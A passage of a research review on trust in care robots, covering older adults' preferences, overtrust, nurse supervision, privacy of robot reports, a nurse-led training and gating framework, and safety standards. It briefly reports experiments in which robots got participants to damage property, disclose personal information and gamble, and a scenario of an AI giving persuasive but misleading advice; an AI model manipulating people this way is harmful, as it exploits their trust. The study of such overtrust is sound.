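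For bathing, independent people clearly preferred a human, with an average score of 1.86. Partially dependent people (3.37) and dependent people (3.56) slightly preferred a robot. Dependence accounted for about half of the variation in answers, a very large effect for a survey of this kind. People who need help with bathing probably know what it is like to have someone else wash them, while the others have to guess. Schönmann and colleagues likewise suggest that an "empathy gap" makes it hard for people to imagine the preferences of someone in a very different situation.

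People who needed care still preferred humans for some tasks. All three groups wanted a human to help them eat, with averages around 2.4. Across the whole sample, people most strongly preferred a human for deciding which medicine to take (2.11), but leaned towards a robot for reminders to take it (3.54).

Lee and colleagues asked people to imagine a robot that did each task as well as a human. Respondents therefore chose between two equally competent helpers and did not have to decide whether they would trust a real bathing robot not to hurt them. The researchers recruited people in public places, so the survey probably missed many people who cannot go out. They also excluded anyone with a diagnosis of cognitive impairment, and these are the people who would find it hardest to check what a robot is doing.

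Younger people are not necessarily more open to care robots. Carvalho, Raimundo and Piçarra (2026) surveyed 235 adults, mostly around Lisbon, for *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults*. Members of Generation Z reported more fear and discomfort than Generation X and the baby boomers did. Respondents of all generations rated the robots' usefulness well above their emotional trust in them, and they accepted robots for shopping and housework more readily than for bathing or toileting. The sample was not representative, but the result gives reason to doubt that resistance will disappear as people who grew up with computers get old.

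Older people can also be more positive about robots than the professionals who care for them. Tobis, Piasek-Skupna and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots*, introduced the humanoid robot TIAGo to 48 older people from Polish day care units and, separately, to 53 professional caregivers, in group sessions of 60 to 90 minutes where people could try it out. The older people agreed more strongly that a robot should be an assistant and that it could reduce loneliness, averaging 4.4 out of 5 on both statements against the caregivers' 4.0. Both groups doubted that older people were ready to interact with a robot, with averages just above 2.

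The caregivers included students and were on average 37 years younger than the older people, so the two groups differed in much more than their roles in care. Still, a care home that asked only its staff whether residents would like a robot could get the wrong answer.

### When the robot makes a mistake

People may trust a robot less after it makes a mistake. *Friendly but Faulty* (Giorgi, Tirotto and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot study of older adults' trust in a social robot that made an error with medication. *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services* (Masala and Giorgi, 2025), a later article by two of the researchers, reports that participants liked a robot that acted benevolently and used touch, but their trust fell significantly after the error, however friendly the robot was.

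A study at Drexel University had a similar result with Pepper. According to Humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*, errors reduced participants' trust and reliance whether or not the robot used social gestures. Exploratory results suggest that the gestures may have worsened this effect, because people reacted to the expressive robot's mistakes more as if a person had let them down. Sweeney worried that friendly behaviour leads people to trust a robot without good evidence. These studies are mildly reassuring on that point, since friendly behaviour did not make people overlook an error they had seen.

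*Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) compared younger and older people's reactions to errors by robots that fed them or bathed them in bed, and found that the loss of trust varied with both the task and the age group. The older participants, none of whom had experience with robots, were more likely to judge the feeding robot on its cost, its ethics or whether it seemed acceptable. People who object to being fed by a robot may not care much about how accurately it does so.

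It is good that trust falls after an error, because calibrated trust has to reflect performance. But trust falls only if the person notices the error. Experiments on mistakes have to use ones that participants can see, or there would be no reaction to measure. If a robot at home gives a woman a wrong tablet that looks like the right one, she has no reason to trust it less, and her trust may grow each morning that nothing seems to go wrong.

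Trust can also spread from a harmless task to a dangerous one. In *I am Robot, Your Health Adviser for Older Adults*, Giorgi, Minutolo and colleagues (2023) had older adults ask NAO, a small humanoid robot, about vitamins and other supplements. Gul and colleagues list 30 participants, aged 60 to 80. A fictional human dispenser had supplied some supplements and told participants to ask the robot about them. The robot gave some participants only neutral information, but recommended to others a supplement that the dispenser had not supplied.

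Participants continued to trust the robot in both cases, and those who trusted it more were more willing to follow its advice. Masala and Giorgi add that people who had received recommendations still trusted the robot to recommend medicines for more severe conditions. Those who had received only information trusted it less about medicines than about supplements. The experiment gave no evidence that the robot could advise on severe illness, but participants may have seen it as an expert because it had recommended a vitamin.

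### Following a faulty robot

Overtrust is easiest to recognise when people keep obeying a robot that has visibly failed. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, summarises several such experiments. Robinette and colleagues put people in a realistic emergency with a robot that had already behaved faultily. Participants still tended strongly to follow the robot instead of the emergency signs. In an experiment by Salem and colleagues, a faulty robot made odd requests, and participants carried out most of them, even when this damaged property or gave away information.

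Participants in Salem's experiment rated the erratic robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were no less willing to do what it asked. This is a problem for much of the research on care recipients, which relies on questionnaires. A questionnaire alone would have recorded a sensible loss of trust and missed the overtrust in how participants behaved.

Participants in such experiments may be obeying the researchers rather than the robot. Gul and colleagues note that the people who obeyed a robot partly because they saw it as an extension of the researchers were also enthusiastic about taking part in an experiment. They may have reasonably assumed that a university would not let a robot lead them into danger.

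A care-home resident might do what a robot tells her because she assumes that the staff who brought it in would have stopped it if it were wrong. This is consistent with Cameron and colleagues' model, in which users judge a robot partly by who deployed it. Her obedience is fairly sensible if a nurse does check the robot, but if nobody does, she is overtrusting it and has no way to tell.

People with bad intentions could exploit this obedience. Aroyo and colleagues describe further experiments in which a robot got participants to reveal sensitive personal information, conform to its suggestions and gamble money.

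Family members may not be a reliable safeguard either. Aroyo and colleagues cite an argument from work on robotic exoskeletons for children that parents can be too emotionally invested to assess the risks properly. The same could happen to a husband or daughter who badly needs the robot to work.

### Does professional supervision raise trust?

Telling people that a professional is checking the robot might change very little if they already assume it. If they do not, it might reassure them or make them wonder why the robot needs checking. The nurses in *Inpatient Nurses' Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots* wanted robots to operate under human supervision, but patients might feel differently.

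No known experiment has directly tested whether a nurse's supervision affects care recipients' trust in a robot. A simple test would give them all the same robot, tell half of them that a nurse checks its work and can stop it, and compare the two groups' trust. Gul and colleagues note that most of the studies they reviewed paired one person with one robot, and that researchers have not fully explored how a carer's presence affects trust.

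The closest experiment is by Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues, in *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*. They told 17 participants that a human operator was controlling a Pepper robot and 16 others that it was acting independently, but the researchers controlled it remotely in both groups. The first group saw the control room, and the operator adjusted the robot before each task and announced that it was ready. The robot then asked participants to show it an identity document, feed a cat, play Sudoku and dance.

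Participants who believed the robot had a human operator did not trust it more than those who believed it was independent. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they went along with the robot's requests, or in how reliable, capable or ethical they thought it was. The only significant difference in trust was that participants who believed the robot was independent rated it as more sincere (6.36 against 5.16).

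This is only weak evidence that supervision makes no difference. The participants were aged 19 to 40 and were not care recipients, and the operator was not a care professional. The operator was also supposed to be steering the robot rather than overseeing one that worked on its own. Repeated adjustments may have made the robot look unreliable.

The groups also had only 16 and 17 people, which is usually enough to detect a difference of about one standard deviation but not a moderate effect. In the experiment by Schönmann and colleagues, comfort with human and robot caregivers differed by 0.45 standard deviations. Fallahi and colleagues would have needed almost 80 people in each group to detect an effect of that size reliably.

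Even the difference in sincerity could be due to chance. The researchers compared four trust ratings, and if these were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be almost one in five.

Earlier research on how autonomy affects trust is mixed. Fallahi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which greater autonomy tended to increase trust, and a study in which trust dropped when robots performed essential tasks without human supervision. The stakes might explain the difference. People might care a great deal about supervision when a robot handles their insulin, though few would care about it during a game of Sudoku.

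Research on medical software offers some indirect evidence. Nare and Jurewicz (2024), in *Assessing Patient Trust in Automation in Health Care Systems*, simulated an emergency department in which participants entered symptoms into a tool that classified their cardiac risk as high, medium or low. The tool had no automation, partial automation or full automation. Participants rated their trust in each version from 1 to 10 and trusted the fully automated version least.

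Reviews of medical AI mostly agree with this result. *Perceptions and Needs of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care to Increase Adoption* covers 26 studies and reports that many patients preferred a combination of AI and human care, although respondents in two of the studies trusted AI about as much as a physician's diagnosis. According to *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, people rely on a system more appropriately when a clinician approves its recommendations, and they may distrust or reject fully autonomous systems.

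These findings support keeping a clinician involved, but they may not apply to robots. A doctor who approves a risk score can correct it before anyone acts on it, whereas a nurse who supervises a bathing robot may be in another room and may not be able to intervene before its arm slips. Patients could reasonably trust the first kind of supervision and distrust the second, even though both have "a human in the loop".

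A professional might also raise trust by vouching for the robot. Giorgi and colleagues, in their study of supplements, expected participants' trust to be more resilient if a human specialist presented the robot as an expert. But the dispenser sent both groups to the robot, so we cannot tell how much the referral contributed. Masala and Giorgi think such an endorsement may increase trust and compliance, but say the size of the effect needs further investigation.

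Some people might care more about controlling the robot themselves than about having a professional supervise it. In *Do it my way!* (2023), 17 people tried a simulated feeding robot with three levels of control over its behaviour. The more control they had, the more trustworthy and comfortable they found it. The older people in the study by Tobis and colleagues also agreed strongly that the older person should control the robot (4.6 out of 5). They were just as willing to let it tell a relative or caregiver about their health problems (4.7), so they apparently did not see other people's involvement as a threat to their control. They might feel differently about a supervisor who could overrule them when they told the robot to stop.

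An experiment on supervision would also have to check whether any extra trust was deserved. Suppose a care home tells residents that a nurse reads the robot's log every evening, and they stop checking the tablets it gives them. The nurse may find a fault in time to prevent more errors the next day, but she can't stop a resident from taking a wrong tablet that morning. If she skips the log on busy evenings, the announcement has made residents less safe than when they checked for themselves. Researchers would therefore need to vary both what the nurse does and what residents hear about it, then record which residents still check their tablets.

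## What nurses and other care workers trust

How much a nurse trusts a robot partly determines whether she reads its log every evening, so her trust affects residents who have no say in it.

Researchers have seldom measured care workers' trust in robots directly. Müller, Islertas and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing trust in healthcare robotics*, searched three databases for studies from 2015 to 2025 in which health professionals interacted with a robot and researchers assessed their trust in it. They found only three studies, with 17, 20 and 30 participants. Most of the evidence on care workers comes from studies of whether they would accept a robot or what they expect of one.

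### Three small studies of trust

In the study with 17 participants, doctors and nurses received advice on scheduling labour ward rooms from either NAO, a small humanoid robot, or a computer. They trusted the two about equally and made about as many errors with each, although they liked the robot more. Newmarker (2016), in *How Chatty Robots Could Help Labor Ward Nurses*, reports that nurses accepted the robot's recommendations 90% of the time and rejected deliberately bad ones just as often. Gombolay (2018), in *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, reports that a physical robot seemed to help people adjust how much they relied on the advice when its quality changed.

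This is calibrated trust, and it could make a nurse and robot together much safer than the robot alone. If ten of the robot's 100 suggestions were bad, nurses this accurate would follow 81 of the 90 good ones and only one of the bad ones. But these nurses knew the work well enough to recognise a bad room plan. A nurse who reads a blood pressure off a robot's screen may have nothing to compare it with unless she measures it again.

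Vallée and colleagues studied 30 hospital and nursing-home workers in France. Their robot, Miroki, had an expressive face and a hidden human operator. Staff trusted it more when the researchers introduced it as someone rather than as a machine, and a more expressive face raised their trust further. Neither change made Miroki better at its job. Müller and colleagues nevertheless list both among the ways to foster trust, though a friendly introduction would be a poor reason to trust the hospital robot they are developing, which is meant to take blood samples and change wound dressings.

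Only one of the three studies took place in everyday working conditions. Leoste, Lubi and colleagues (2025) used temi, the wheeled screen, in a nursing clinic in Tallinn for two weeks and reported the results in *Evaluating Social Assistive Robots in Clinical Nursing Care*. The robot guided visitors, delivered light items and patrolled the corridors in the evening and at night. Before the trial, 11 of 20 staff called it trustworthy, two called it untrustworthy and seven were unsure. Afterwards, three of five staff called it trustworthy and two were unsure.

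Müller and colleagues conclude that trust increased after interaction with the robot, but their figures barely support that. The share who trusted it rose from 55% to 60%, but only five people answered the second questionnaire. If one of the three who trusted the robot had answered differently, the share would have fallen to 40%. The clinic had 45 employees, and the second questionnaire went mainly to those who came to a closing seminar, so people who had lost interest in the robot were probably missing. The three who trusted it at the end may also have trusted it at the start.

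### Accepting a robot and trusting it

Acceptance usually means being willing to use a technology, and care workers, like care recipients, can accept a robot without trusting it.

In *Nurses’ Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care*, Friese, Klebbe and Heimann-Steinert (2026) had 30 current and former care workers test a robot in a simulated ward in Berlin. Most were nurses or nursing assistants. In pairs, they took turns as nurse and patient while the robot passed on messages and brought small items and drinks. The participant playing the nurse sent the robot off with a smartphone app and did paperwork in the meantime. The robot weighed 133 kg, moved at no more than 1.4 km an hour and had an emergency stop button on each side.

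Participants rated the robot very easy to use, with a median of 20 out of 21. Their median intention to use it was 224.5 out of 300, but individual scores ranged from 0 to 300. Scepticism, which covers distrust and perceived risks, was low, at 10.5 on a scale from 4 to 28. Intention to use the robot correlated most strongly with finding it useful (0.74) and was lower among more sceptical participants (−0.52).

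These are good results for a robot that brings drinks. But the sessions lasted about 90 minutes, the robot's developers had designed the tasks with nurses' help, and the worst likely outcome was that a bottle of water would arrive late. The results don't show that nurses who would gladly use this robot would let another one lift a patient.

The largest of the recent studies covers riskier tasks, but its participants saw the robots only on video. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 298 caregivers recruited through an online panel, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. All reported professional experience in healthcare or an affiliation with it. They rated each of four robots on several scales from 1 to 7.

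| What the robot does | Overall rating, US | Overall rating, Mexico and Chile | Intention to use, US | Intention to use, Mexico and Chile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers supplies | 5.84 | 6.21 | 4.85 | 3.67 |
| Helps patients into bed | 5.46 | 6.10 | 4.35 | 3.74 |
| Monitors vital signs | 5.73 | 6.09 | 4.52 | 3.78 |
| Helps patients walk | 6.07 | 6.59 | 4.34 | 3.55 |

Caregivers in Mexico and Chile rated every robot higher than American caregivers did, but were less inclined to use any of them. The exoskeleton, a robot worn on the body to help patients walk, had the highest overall rating in both groups and the lowest intention to use. The intention questions asked whether people planned or expected to use the robot within the next 12 or 24 months, so someone who admires an exoskeleton but works in a hospital that could never afford one should answer no. Caregivers in Mexico and Chile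 often mentioned cost in their written comments, and Londoño and colleagues think this may explain the gap. Intention to use is therefore a poor measure of trust, at least when comparing countries.

Professional caregivers may also be less enthusiastic than the people they care for, as they were in the Polish comparison by Tobis and colleagues.

### How the task matters

Londoño and colleagues found that the type of robot explained less than 2% of the variation on every scale for which they reported this figure. Whether participants liked care robots in general mattered far more than which of the four robots they were rating. The written comments are more informative about why care workers might trust a robot with one task and not another.

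Nurses and other care workers worry least about robots that handle logistics. The caregivers in Londoño's study thought that a delivery robot would free staff for other work, though some asked who would take the blame if it brought the wrong drugs to the wrong room. Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues (2026), in *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, held seven online focus groups with 38 intensive care nurses in Istanbul. The groups discussed five invented scenarios, including a robot that helps patients move and an AI system that makes a persuasive but misleading recommendation. These nurses also welcomed help with transport and paperwork, but some would let a robot carry supplies and not give medication.

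The same care worker can both welcome and fear a robot that lifts patients. Care workers know that lifting hurts their backs, and nurses in *Inpatient Nurses’ Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots*, an interview study of 16 nurses in Singapore, hoped that robots would prevent injuries. Some of Londoño's caregivers also thought that a patient might feel less exposed with a machine than with a person. But they feared that the robot would malfunction and drop someone, and the American caregivers rated the bed robot lowest overall of the four.

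Londoño and colleagues conclude that caregivers prefer robots for logistical and physically demanding tasks over those that need close interpersonal contact. Their figures only partly fit this. The favourite was the exoskeleton, which is strapped to the patient's body, and it was preferred to a robot that gets patients into bed, even though that task is physically demanding. Londoño and colleagues suggest that people see an exoskeleton as supporting the patient's own movement rather than doing a caregiver's job. It may also matter that patients can stop while walking but not while a robot is carrying them.

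Several caregivers objected to having robots measure vital signs, even though the task seems ideal for a machine. Taking a pulse also gives a caregiver a chance to talk to the patient and notice how she looks. One caregiver expected that trainees would no longer learn to take these measurements themselves. That would weaken supervision as well as care, since a nurse who has rarely taken blood pressure by hand is less likely to suspect a wrong reading.

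None of the robots in Londoño's study kept people company, so we cannot use it to compare company with the other tasks. Staff in Tallinn suggested that temi could chat with patients, read them the news and play audiobooks. A nurse in Singapore found the idea of a robot giving counselling "a bit weird", and the Istanbul nurses did not believe that a robot could reassure a frightened patient. Care workers seem to distinguish between entertaining someone and comforting them. This is similar to the difference between the robot, which listens to Edith's stories about Tom, and Maria, who can share her grief.

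Care workers' trust also depends on who the patient is. Caregivers in all three countries in Londoño's study doubted that robots belonged in psychiatric or children's wards, because patients there might not understand what the robot was. One Istanbul nurse would not trust AI with children at all, because even a small mistake could kill a child.

### The conditions care workers set

Nurses in both Istanbul and Singapore wanted to be able to overrule a robot. One Istanbul nurse said the robot should ask first and let her decide whether it should go ahead. Others wanted to decide when to use, delay or stop it. One pointed out that nurses question doctors' orders, so they should question an AI system too. Nurses also expected to be blamed if they followed bad advice and a patient was harmed.

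The demand for "control" has to mean something different for each task, because a stop button does not give a nurse the same power over every robot. Stopping the Berlin robot in a corridor makes somebody's drink late, but stopping a lifting robot halfway to the wheelchair leaves the patient hanging in the air, and the nurse then needs a safe way to get him down.

Nurses also wanted to keep their own clinical judgement. If a monitor and an AI system both indicated a problem, nurses in the Istanbul group would still look at the patient before acting, because the monitor's figures might be wrong. Some wanted a nurse present whenever a robot was with a patient. One said, "The robot should not enter the patient's room when I am not there."

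This is a sensible rule for an unproven robot, but it could use up the time the robot is supposed to save. One of Londoño's caregivers complained that a lifting robot would be slow and need watching throughout. Suppose, with invented figures, that moving a patient by hand takes two nurses ten minutes, and that a robot takes 12 minutes with one nurse watching. The robot saves eight minutes of nursing time. But if one nurse with an ordinary hoist could do the job in ten minutes, the robot takes two minutes more of her time. It might still be worth having to protect her back, but it wouldn't ease the staff shortage.

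The Singapore nurses expected this problem. One asked whether a robot would be "a helping hand or extra workload". They wanted training during working hours, practice before using the robot on the ward, and technicians who could fix it quickly. They also asked for small pilots that would give staff time to learn how reliable it was.

Some of their other suggestions would win people over without telling them much about the robot. One nurse thought a single enthusiastic colleague could persuade everyone else. That may be true, but the staff would then be trusting their colleague, much as Edith might accept a robot because Maria recommends it. A pilot is more useful because it can show staff that the robot works badly.

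The researchers in Singapore conclude that an organisation has to design and govern trust rather than treat it only as an attitude of individual nurses. They call for clear task boundaries, rules for escalating problems, procedures for when the robot is out of service, and a way to report incidents. A nurse has more reason to trust a robot if she knows that someone reads her incident reports.

These conditions come from people with little or no experience of working with a robot. In Istanbul, 35 of the 38 nurses had never or only rarely used AI for problems in intensive care. The Singapore hospital had tried a few robots on a small scale, but none of the nurses interviewed had used one regularly. Both groups were also young, with average ages of 28 and 26. Older nurses who remember earlier equipment that was supposed to save time might set different conditions.

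### Does trust last?

Expectations can change quickly once a robot arrives. In Tallinn, 12 of 20 staff thought beforehand that robots could make their work easier, but only one of the five who answered afterwards still did. All five considered robots safe, though, and four were willing to use them in their daily work. The sample is as weak here as it is for trust, but the pattern is plausible, since two weeks is long enough for staff to find that a robot does no harm but doesn't help much.

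A Korean study of a robotic bed had similar results. *Changes in Technology Acceptance of Smart Care Beds Among Long-Term Care Workers* reports on 20 care workers before and after they used a bed that repositions people to prevent pressure ulcers. Their ratings of how easy it was to use rose by about 20%, but their ratings of its usefulness and their intention to use it did not change significantly. Practice seems to make people more comfortable with a robot sooner than it convinces them that they need one.

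How care workers' trust changes over months is much less clear. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?*, a review of 40 studies of robots in hospitals, is fairly optimistic. Thirteen of the studies discuss familiarity, and several describe sceptical employees who became more accepting and satisfied after working with a robot. Two report that knowledge, reliability and satisfaction grew over a longer period. The review advises hospitals and staff to be patient.

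More time with a robot does not always lead a hospital to keep it. MultiCare, the American hospital group, dropped its Moxi robots even though its nurses had used them for far longer than anyone in Tallinn or Berlin. Nobody measured those nurses' trust. Hospitals that give up on a robot may also be less likely to produce a study of how staff grew to like it.

*Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities* (2026) compares two separate periods in which staff had a communication robot in their work areas. Their ratings of its safety and their intention to keep using it did not change significantly between the periods. Staff rated it somewhat more favourably on a few points, such as competence, but these differences were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

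Müller and colleagues call for long-term studies, which would give staff more chance to see a robot fail. If a robot makes 20 deliveries a day and takes one in 500 to the wrong place, a two-week trial of 280 deliveries has about a 57% chance (0.998²⁸⁰) of including no errors. Over six months, staff could expect about seven errors.

Nurses' trust in a care robot should rise only if the robot is reliable, so higher trust after six months would not be good in itself. A useful study would record how often nurses check the robot's work in the first month and the sixth, and how many of its errors they catch. If they check half as often and miss twice as many errors by the sixth month, patients are less safe even though the nurses are more comfortable with the robot.

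### When the robot reports to staff

A care robot can help nurses supervise it by reporting what it has done. But most of what it does involves a resident, so its reports often contain information about her too.

In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) describe their work in a Swiss nursing home, where they were helping to design a robot that would find residents, remind them of therapy appointments and walk with them to the therapy room. They held interviews and focus groups with five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. For each of the robot's tasks, interviewees explained what mattered to them and chose the three most important of 14 values printed on cards. Interviewees mentioned competence most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety.

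Caregivers wanted the robot to tell them whether it had found a resident and when a resident seemed unwell. Therapists wanted to know if someone refused to come. Both groups also wanted the robot to carry reports between them, for example on how a session had gone. Zhong and Schmiedel conclude that staff trust the robot more if they can stay informed and step in. The caregivers were also willing to help the robot, for instance by getting a resident dressed when it asked.

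Residents had a different reason to trust the robot. One said that trusting it meant being convinced that anything said to it would stay confidential. Caregivers broadly agreed, but made an exception for information about a resident's physical and psychological condition. That exception covers a lot of what a resident might confide. If Edith tells the robot that she has hardly slept since Tom's birthday, for example, she is both confiding in it and describing her psychological condition.

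Zhong and Schmiedel warn that residents could feel that staff were watching them through the robot, which could erode their autonomy. They did not measure whether anyone felt watched, and the robot was still being designed. But a similar worry arose in the LEGO workshop by Cameron and colleagues, where people who had imagined a discreet robot began to wonder who else was listening.

Care workers can disagree about when a robot should monitor someone. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study by Kim and colleagues about a robot that films an older person in the bathroom to detect falls. Medical staff were concerned about dignity and wanted the filming to stop when the person asked. Caregivers thought they needed to observe the person to do their job. The designers responded with software that analyses the person's joint movements without storing the camera images, which reduces the intrusion but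 does not give the person the right to refuse.

In Tallinn, staff could watch the corridors at night through temi's live video. Leoste and colleagues thought this protected patients' privacy because the robot recorded nothing. That prevents anyone from watching the video later, but a woman walking to the toilet in her nightdress may still object to being watched live. She may not realise that staff can see her through the robot, whereas she would know if a nurse in the corridor had seen her. The researchers did not ask patients what they thought of the patrols.

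Zhong and Schmiedel propose that the robot ask a resident's permission before telling staff that she is unwell. This respects her wishes, but it works badly when she is too confused or ill to answer. Frequent requests could also annoy her, for example if the robot asks every time she sighs.

A better arrangement might be to agree with residents in advance on what the robot reports. It could always call for help after a fall or a collapse. It could report a missed task to staff without giving the reason, as the Berlin robot's app did when a patient turned down a drink. What a resident says in conversation would stay private unless she agreed to share it. Someone would still have to decide for residents who cannot make such an agreement. Missed tasks can also be revealing even without a reason, since a nurse who sees that Edith has skipped therapy three times this week will guess that something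 is wrong, and probably should go and ask her.

Staff also have a practical reason to respect these limits. If Edith learns from a nurse's sympathetic remark that the robot passed on what she said about Tom, she may stop telling it anything, even that she feels dizzy.

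## Professional supervision of design and testing

Before a robot starts working with a resident, the care home can decide what the robot may repeat about that person. Care professionals can also decide in advance which tasks the robot may do, which it may never do, when it must call a person, and how reliable it must be. These decisions matter most for mistakes that happen too fast for a nurse to prevent, such as a robot's arm slipping while it washes someone.

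*Virtual Reality–Enabled Physical AI Training for Supportive Nursing Robotics* (Kim, 2026) proposes a detailed way to make these decisions. Developers outside nursing build most healthcare robots and offer nurses a finished product. Kim wants nurses to define the robot's job and help train it. Nobody has tested the proposed framework as a whole. Kim developed it from existing research, without input from practising nurses, patients or administrators, and thinks nurses on a particular ward should rework it before anyone builds anything.

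### Setting the robot's limits

Nurses would start with a task library, which groups nursing work by how much harm a mistake could do. They would then place each group in one of four zones on a "role-boundary map".

| Zone | What the robot may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent execution | Act alone | Carry supplies to the nurses' station |
| Nurse-confirmed execution | Act after a nurse has checked | Take an item to a particular patient's room |
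| Gated expansion | Nothing at first, and more only after further tests | Help to reposition a patient |
| Permanently prohibited | Nothing | Give medication or make clinical decisions |

Under these rules, the robot in Edith's home could never give her tablets, even if it made fewer errors than the night staff. This preserves a nurse's chance to notice that Edith might be dizzy, but it also means that no evidence could change the rule. The home could keep some of the benefit by having the robot carry the tablets to a nurse to give out. The robot also could not wash Edith at first, because washing involves direct physical contact.

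Nurses would also write the escalation rules, which determine when the robot must stop and call a person. Kim's robot would stop immediately if it pushed too hard, encountered a situation unlike its training, or its confidence fell below the threshold for that task. One way to estimate confidence is to run the same neural network several times with random parts switched off. If the answers differ widely, the robot should not act on any of them. But a network can give the same wrong answer every time, so a confidence threshold will miss some errors.

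An engineer can measure how many errors the robot makes at each threshold for calling a nurse, but a nurse is better placed to judge which errors are acceptable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot handles 100 requests a day and would get five of them wrong. With a cautious threshold, it refers 20 requests to a nurse, including all five errors. With a looser one, it refers ten, including four of the errors. The nurse is interrupted half as often, but the robot makes one mistake a day. That may be acceptable if it brings the wrong blanket, but not if it brings a biscuit to someone who can't swallow safely.

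### Rehearsal and release

The robot would learn its tasks in virtual reality. Nurses would show it how to do a task, mark unsafe actions and explain why they are unsafe. They might also warn it that a corridor is usually crowded when shifts change. The robot would first copy their demonstrations, and then the nurses would correct its own attempts. These corrections matter because a robot that has only seen tasks done well may not know how to recover from a small mistake, and one mistake can lead to another.

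The simulation gets harder as the robot improves. The robot first has to find its way around a ward, then also deal with moving staff and changes in routine, and finally provide physical assistance and respond to rare emergencies. Developers also build a "digital twin", a continuously updated model of one real ward that includes its doorways, equipment, staffing and busiest routes.

The robot then has to pass four gates, each of which requires a sign-off:

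1. In virtual reality, testers measure its accuracy, its collisions and how well it judges when to call for help.
2. In the digital twin, they check whether its routes and timing suit the ward's work.
3. In a real clinical area without patients, they test the physical robot, including how quickly a nurse can override it.
4. In a working ward, under supervision, they measure staff workload, nurses' trust and the quality of care.

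Nobody may skip a gate, and a robot whose performance gets worse must return to an earlier one. Nursing leaders, biomedical engineers and safety officers must review the results together before a robot moves from the third gate to the fourth.

Kim does not give numerical pass marks because they depend on the task and the ward. This is reasonable, but a hospital that has already paid for a robot may be tempted to choose easy pass marks. It would help to set them before anyone sees the results.

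The fourth gate would be a better test if it measured not how much nurses trust the robot but whether they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, as the labour ward nurses did with NAO's advice.

### Designing with the people who need care

Zhong and Schmiedel describe the philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe's care-centred framework, in which designers examine the setting, the care practice, the people involved, the type of robot, and how four care values appear in the practice. Three of these values, attentiveness, responsibility and competence, fall to caregivers. The fourth, reciprocity, belongs to care recipients, who take part in the relationship as well as receiving a service.

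Designers can use this method to find problems that a ranking of tasks by risk would miss. A robot that takes a resident's pulse is unlikely to hurt her, so designers using a risk map might allow it early on. But if they also asked about attentiveness, they would notice that the resident would lose contact with a nurse, and might have the robot fetch the equipment instead. Van Wynsberghe has used the method to guide the conceptual design of a robot, but Zhong and Schmiedel point out that there is little empirical research on such values in practice.

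A project with one couple shows in more detail what users and professionals can change. Henry Evans has quadriplegia and cannot speak, and his wife Jane does most of his care. *Immersive participatory design of assistive robots to support older adults* (Olatunji, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how an occupational therapist and a robotics engineer lived with the couple twice, for two weeks each time. They brought an early version of Stretch, the robot that Brian Marquis now has at home. The team asked Henry and Jane which daily activities mattered most to them, then adapted the robot to those activities.

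Henry steered the robot on a computer screen by moving his head. When he used it to feed himself, its arm blocked the left and middle of the screen, so he and the engineers put a new set of buttons on the right. This made the robot safer as well as more convenient, since he needed to reach the controls while it was holding a spoon to his mouth. The engineers also let him record a movement and replay it later, for example to turn on a light. Jane told them she was never going to open a laptop to use the robot, so they gave her voice commands.

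Other changes were more specific to Henry. He designed a tool that the robot could use to pause the vibrating vest that clears his airways. The vest was so loud that he had trouble calling Jane while it was on. The therapist cut his foam towel holder from four inches to one so that he could wipe his mouth better.

Henry's average rating of how well he could do his chosen activities rose by 68%, and Jane's rose by 48%. Both were also more satisfied. But the couple had helped build what they were rating, they had years of experience with robots, and two experts were on hand throughout. The control software still crashed often, and the robot's automatic positioning was unreliable.

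The ratings don't show how safe the robot was. The team limited its arm to 10 centimetres a second so that researchers had time to stop it. Kim's target for a nurse's override is less than half a second. In that time, this arm could still move up to five centimetres, which is a long way when the spoon is already in someone's mouth.

Other Stretch projects also changed the robot. *Situated Participatory Design* (2023) added three cameras and a louder speaker, and switched to a slower voice after participants commented on the original one. In *Robotic support for older adults with cognitive and mobility impairments*, an operator simulated voice control with a game controller, so older adults judged a robot that was supposed to work as expected. Designers can learn from such a study what people want from a robot, but not how they would cope when it misheard them.

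### What safety standards cover

Makers can also test a robot against technical standards. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), usually known as ISO 13482, is the current international safety standard for personal care robots. It covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people, and robots that carry them. A consumer brochure from BSI, the British standards body, lists the hazards makers have to assess: batteries, water and extreme temperatures, falling over, collisions, navigation errors, and wrong decisions by the robot. Makers also have to label the controls and provide a manual with clear warnings.

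These hazards are serious in care. A humanoid that trips could injure someone with limited mobility (Fortune, 2026). Stretch is less dangerous in this respect because it weighs 23 kg and most of the weight is in its base.

However, ISO 13482 does not cover ethical issues. A robot could therefore meet the standard and still tell staff what Edith said in confidence, or give the home an excuse to leave her alone all day. The standard also excludes robots that count as medical devices, which have to meet other requirements.

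ISO is preparing a second edition of the standard, *Robotics*, which extends it to service robots in homes and businesses and considers physical contact between robots and people. As of June 2026, it was a final draft awaiting approval. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports the policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee's criticism that the update sets no limits and proposes no test methods for the complexities of people and robots working together. If Lee is right, two makers could assess the same hazard and reach different conclusions about how much risk is acceptable.

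IEC's *Functional performance criteria for AAL robots used in connected home environment* (2025) is a newer standard for robots that support older or disabled people at home. It covers how well robots perform services such as monitoring, communication and mobility support, but explicitly excludes safety. A family that sees this standard on the box could easily take it to mean the robot is safe.

### Testing robots that use language models

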